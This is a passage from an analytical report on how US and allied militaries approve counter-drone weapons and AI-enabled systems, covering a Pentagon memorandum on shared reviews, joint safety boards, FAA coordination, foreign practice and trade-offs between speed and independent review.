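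The corrected copy mostly changed how legal reviews are handled. Components now send finished reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser, instead of through a deputy counsel assigned to uncrewed systems. Vincent also reports that Hegseth removed a sentence describing the task force as part of the portfolio manager's organisation. In June the Department of War had given the task force's director responsibility for counter-drone work under that manager, but left the task force's staff where they were. A weapons board that disagreed with the task force about a hazard might not know who could settle the disagreement.

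### What the memorandum leaves undefined

A ban on repeat reviews makes sense if nothing has changed, so it matters who decides that and how. Neither the press release nor the published accounts define a "use case". The interceptor would shoot down small drones near a military site in both the desert and the harbour, and an impatient commander could call that the same use. The general rule on earlier approvals is looser because it applies to commanders who face the same *threat*, and the same drone can threaten both an empty desert base and a harbour full of ferries.

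The phrase "creates a new risk" is also too narrow for trained models. Suppose reviewers have already listed mistaking birds for drones as a hazard, and retraining raises the chance of mistaking a gull for a drone from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50. Retraining has made a known risk 20 times worse without creating a new one, so the rule, read literally, would prevent another review. A board could argue that new weights make a new configuration, but Hegseth doesn't appear to have settled whether they do.

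When one service relies on another's review, it is unclear who accepts the remaining risk. MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, still requires someone to accept that risk before people are exposed to it. The safest reading is that each service must name its own official to do so.

The 30-day limit is weaker than it sounds because silence doesn't count as approval. That rule is a sensible safeguard, although the secretary's staff probably know less about fuzes than the board that hasn't answered. The lawyers' 10 days begin only when they have the necessary information. For a recogniser, that includes its error rates near civilians, which the programme may not have measured.

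Refusing a request is now more work than granting it. An official who refuses must sign an explanation, and, according to Vincent, senior officials must record the refusal as a "risk of inaction". The accounts mention no new paperwork on the risk of going ahead, beyond the normal risk acceptance. A tired reviewer who is unsure about a case therefore has a reason to approve it. Requiring a short signed explanation for approvals as well as refusals would remove that incentive and add little work.

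Interim approvals also need numerical risk estimates. Suppose the interceptor's recogniser has classified only 299 birds, all correctly. Its error rate could still be almost 1 in 100. If the crew member who checks each mark misses 1 wrong mark in 20, up to 1 bird in 2,000 could trigger a false launch. If 200 birds pass the base each week, the chance of at least one false launch is up to about 10% over one week and 63% over ten. Whether that is "manageable" depends on what lies under the flight path. An interim approval limits the danger only if an official will withdraw permission when the end date passes and the missing tests have not been done.

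Results are not yet available. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published approval times from before or after the memorandum, or to have announced the single cyber process that was due by 28 October. At the task force's anniversary meeting in August, its director, Brigadier General Matt Ross, told the audience that it wasn't "a victory lap" (Vincent, 2026, *One year in, America's counter-drone task force*).

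In April the Pentagon's inspector general began to examine how closely the services were following the task force's guidance on testing, buying and using counter-drone systems. In June the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Interoperability of DoW Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems (C-UAS)* (2026) announced that the review would instead examine how well the systems work together. The new review is less likely than the original to show whether approvals have become faster or safer.

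### Older ways of sharing reviews

American weapons boards have had a formal way of working together for over a decade. The Department of Defense's *Joint Services Weapon Safety Review (JSWSR) Process* (2014) applies when two or more services, or other parts of the department, intend to use the same weapon. For the example aircraft, it would work roughly like this:

1. The programme's safety lead contacts a coordinator from the service in charge of the purchase, who collects each board's requirements.
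2. At least 45 days before the meeting, the programme sends every board the same package of safety data.
3. The boards meet in person or by video, and the programme has about two hours to present its case.
4. The boards sign one set of findings, which also records any position that only one board holds.
5. Officials in each service accept the risk for their own people.

If the boards can't agree, their chairs meet. If that fails, each chair explains the risk in writing or in person, and officials in the affected services decide whether to accept it. The Army might then store the warhead normally while the Navy bans it from certain ships.

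This is a careful design, because the services share the technical work but accept risk separately. For updates, the boards sensibly review only the parts that have changed and any others whose safety the change affects, but they must also consider the effect on the whole system.

The 45 days are a problem for software, because a team that releases a version every 14 days would have three newer ones by the day of the meeting. If Hegseth's 30-day limit starts when a board receives the data package, it would run out before the board met, so either the boards would have to speed up or the secretary's office would receive many notices. The boards also allow review by correspondence, but that takes up to 45 days from receipt.

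The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published how many joint reviews have taken place, how long they took or what problems they found, so it is impossible to tell whether twelve years of this process have saved time.

Common test standards address the same problem earlier, by making results comparable. In March 2026 the task force standardised how the military tests counter-drone equipment, partly to end "redundant" testing. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon counter-drone task force issues guidance on testing, federal surveillance laws* (2026) reports that the task force wanted repeatable tests, so that data wouldn't end up in separate stores "of unknown provenance and inconsistent quality". The guidelines aren't public, so outsiders can't check whether testers must report results separately for haze, dusk or gulls. The task force has also been building an online marketplace that shows other agencies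 the military's test data and users' feedback, according to Air University.

Shared records sometimes fail for mundane administrative reasons. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found that the Pentagon's policy office and the services kept different lists of the sites covered by a counter-drone law. Officials had tried to clarify the matter in 2018, but the lists still differed in May 2025. The department may have similar trouble agreeing on which system configurations it has approved.

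### Bringing in the civil regulator

The FAA, the civil aviation regulator, was the missing participant in the laser incident near El Paso. On 9 November 2026, the departments of Defense, Transportation, Homeland Security, Energy and Justice signed an agreement that gives it a defined role. According to DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026), the FAA will assess the safety of proposed counter-drone systems and recommend ways to reduce the risk. If it still isn't satisfied, it can take its own measures, including closing airspace.

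The FAA had already completed a safety assessment of the military's anti-drone laser, according to MeriTalk's *Five Federal Agencies Agree to Coordinate Counter-Drone Technology, Aviation Safety*. The departments also plan a shared list of approved technologies. A list should work well for a laser, because its beam behaves much the same from one month to the next. But an entry for equipment that contains a trained model would need at least a version number and a description of where people may use the equipment.

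The departments haven't published the agreement. Vincent reports that Liam McKenna, the FAA's acting deputy administrator, said anyone who wants the text must request it under the Freedom of Information Act. Airlines and airports therefore can't yet check whether the agreement requires anybody to call the FAA before firing, the step that was missed in Texas.

### Acceptance between allies

The UK Ministry of Defence accepts other countries' evidence about AI but doesn't treat their approval as its own. Before British forces use a model developed abroad, the Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), who oversees AI in their organisation, must be satisfied that the model and its data meet British policy. This applies even if a British team will train the model further. If the Royal Navy bought the American interceptor, its RAISO would want evidence about human responsibility, bias and reliability.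 An American programme working to different rules might not have collected that evidence in the form the RAISO needs.

The checks are lighter when Britain shares its own AI. The RAISO should be satisfied "as far as possible" that a partner's use would fit British policy, but the ministry acknowledges that partners may use British models in ways that don't. Once another navy has the weights, Britain can do little to stop it retraining the recogniser on different boats.

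NATO is trying to make such evidence easier to compare. Its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board started work on a certification standard for responsible AI in early 2023 and hoped to finish that year, but the British ministry still described it as under development in November 2024. A common certificate would help reviewers read each other's files, but the Royal Navy couldn't use it to determine whether a model that works in the Baltic will work in the Red Sea.

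Recognition is more mature in military aviation. European authorities have agreed a common set of questions about an aviation authority's rules, staff and independence. One authority answers them, and another assesses the answers and may then recognise the first authority's work. Recognition makes it easier to accept certificates and maintenance from abroad, but generally leaves each country free to decide whether to fly a particular aircraft. NATO members have also agreed airworthiness requirements for light uncrewed aircraft. These cover whether the aircraft flies safely and wouldn't help anyone judge how it selects a target.

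Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority is a recent example of a regulator speeding up its own process. On 30 July 2026 it released rewritten military rules for uncrewed aircraft (*Release of DASR Amendment*, 2026). It said evidence showed the old controls were "not supporting investment and speed to capability", but its short statement of reasons contains no figures.

The new rules introduce an Approved UAS Organisation. The name suggests that the regulator will examine an organisation's competence and then give it more freedom over individual aircraft. The Defence Aviation Safety Authority also revised its rules for the lowest-risk "Open" category and its standard scenarios, which are ready-made sets of conditions for common types of flight. Units have 12 months to comply, so useful results are unlikely before late 2027.

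Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority (2025) published a full proposal in October, took comments until 5 December, and released the final rules about nine months after the proposal. Hegseth changed the American approvals in a single memorandum and corrected it five weeks later. Nine months is a long time during a war, but the Australian regulator kept control of its own standards, and people who would have to follow the rules could point out mistakes before the rules were final.

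Britain also has an Open category. The Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1600* (2026) divides uncrewed aircraft into Open, Specific and Certified. The shared name could mislead officials, because each country can set its own limits for aircraft in the category. A visiting Australian unit would still have to show that its drone met the British conditions.

### Four ways to organise approval

Governments could organise the approval of a weapon like the example aircraft in at least four ways.

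| Design | Speed | Expertise | Independence from the buyer | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate authorities with reciprocity | Good for a second user of an unchanged system, poor for frequent updates | Strong in each field | Good, unless officials press a board to accept a weak review | Unclear where the fields meet |
| A lead authority for each system | As slow as the slowest adviser, unless the lead can go ahead without one | Depends on choosing the right lead | Depends on who chooses the lead | Clear |
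| One safety case that all the authorities accept | Slow to write, but all can review it at once | Strong, and every specialist can see the whole system | Weak if the programme writes the case and nobody attacks it | One author, several approvers |
| A single approving body | Quick to settle disputes, but may have long queues | Expensive to build | Depends on whom the body reports to | Clearest |

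Merging offices may not shorten the wait if each reviewer still handles only one field. Suppose the aviation, explosives and autonomy offices each have one reviewer, who needs ten days for an average case and is busy 80% of the time. If cases arrive at random and vary widely in length, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 40 days before a review starts. If the three reviewers worked in one office and could take any case, the average wait would fall to about 11 days. But an aviation engineer isn't qualified to assess a fuze. If each reviewer keeps to one field, the merged office still has three separate queues and an average wait of 40 days.

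Merging might help more with hazards that fall between fields. Suppose each of three reviewers has an 80% chance of missing the armed warhead that returns to the ship, mostly because each assumes it is somebody else's job. If their chances are independent, all three miss it 51% of the time (0.8³). One official with a clear duty to look for such hazards, and a 30% chance of missing this one, would do better. But if each of the three reviewers had that duty and the same 30% chance, all three would miss it less than 3% of the time. The benefit comes from clearly assigning the job, which a government can do without abolishing any authority.

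A lead authority would have that job. The FAA is close to being one for the effects of counter-drone weapons on civil aircraft. It would be hard to choose a lead for the example aircraft. Aviation engineers would be the obvious choice because it flies, but the questions they handle are the easiest to answer and the least related to its worst hazards. An explosives lead would be more likely to find the late aborts but might still overlook the fishing boats. The programme shouldn't choose the lead, because it would be tempted to pick the most lenient office.

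With one safety case, all the authorities would sign the same version of the same document. It would include the aviation and autonomy evidence, so the explosives reviewers would see that version 12 of the recogniser loses confidence late in the dive. But a single poor safety case can reassure everybody who relies on it, as the Nimrod accident showed, so an independent team should look for flaws in the argument before anybody signs. This review would add to the cost, which is hard on a small company selling a cheap drone, and the company that owns the training data may refuse to put it in a shared file.

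A single approving body is the simplest to understand, but it loses its independence if it reports to the people who buy the weapons. This is already a concern with the American portfolio manager. The task force has a similar conflict on a smaller scale. Its director can buy equipment and approve up to $50 million for each counter-drone effort, according to ExecutiveGov's *BG Matt Ross*, and the task force also keeps the shared hazard assessments. Britain's Military Aviation Authority has concentrated power over flying safety without buying any aircraft, which suggests that a country can have a single decision-maker who isn't also the buyer.

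Nobody appears to have compared these designs on similar weapons, so this assessment rests on reasoning and a few cases. The designs can be combined. For the example aircraft, the armed return would probably be caught by an approval process with one safety case, separate specialists who sign the same version, and a lead who must examine how the parts interact. Approval would still take as long as the slowest reviewer.

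### Speed against independence

People who want faster approval can argue that delay leaves people in danger now. A base without defences stays undefended while officials finish their files and, as with the grounded Chinooks, nobody is held accountable for the consequences of waiting. They can also argue that people learn more from using a system than from testing it. Ross told CTC Sentinel (2026) that the task force was created to synchronise work across the department and share what it had learned, instead of relying on "pockets of excellence".

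Counting delay as a risk is right in principle, and a rough calculation shows how it could work. Suppose a counter-drone system would save an average of 0.2 lives a month at a base under regular attack. A three-month review would then lead to 0.6 additional deaths. If the review has a 10% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill two people, it would prevent 0.2 deaths on average, so the base should get the system now. At a quiet base, where the system would save 0.01 lives a month, the same delay would lead to 0.03 additional deaths, so the review should come first.

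The answer therefore depends on an estimate of the threat, which often comes from the people who want the equipment. Ross himself warned an audience of officials and companies in November that it is easy to "confuse a sense of vulnerability with a sense of threat", Vincent reports. He has asked the intelligence agencies for authoritative assessments, which would be a better basis for the calculation than a commander's fears. A single department-wide rule that delay is dangerous gives those fears the same weight as the assessments, unless the commander does the calculation honestly.

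Independent review also protects people who have no say in the purchase. The passengers near El Paso gained little from the quick use of a laser, and a fishing crew gains nothing from a navy's faster drone. Troops and ministers press the buyer to deliver, and none of them represents the fishing crew. Officials can't undo an accident, but they can usually shorten a slow review later by hiring more staff.

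Reciprocity makes independence more important, because it spreads mistakes as well as approvals. If the Army's board misses a fault in the interceptor and three other services accept its review, all four will have the fault. Separate reviews would give three more boards a chance to find it.

Supporters of faster approval reasonably reply that boards reading the same test data tend to miss the same problems. A second review of the desert trials would probably miss whatever the first one missed, and take another three months. It would be better to forbid the Navy's board from repeating the Army's work and require it to test what the Army left out, starting with the gulls and the new camera. Those trials would take a few weeks at the harbour, where the interceptor could stay under an interim approval that required an inert warhead.
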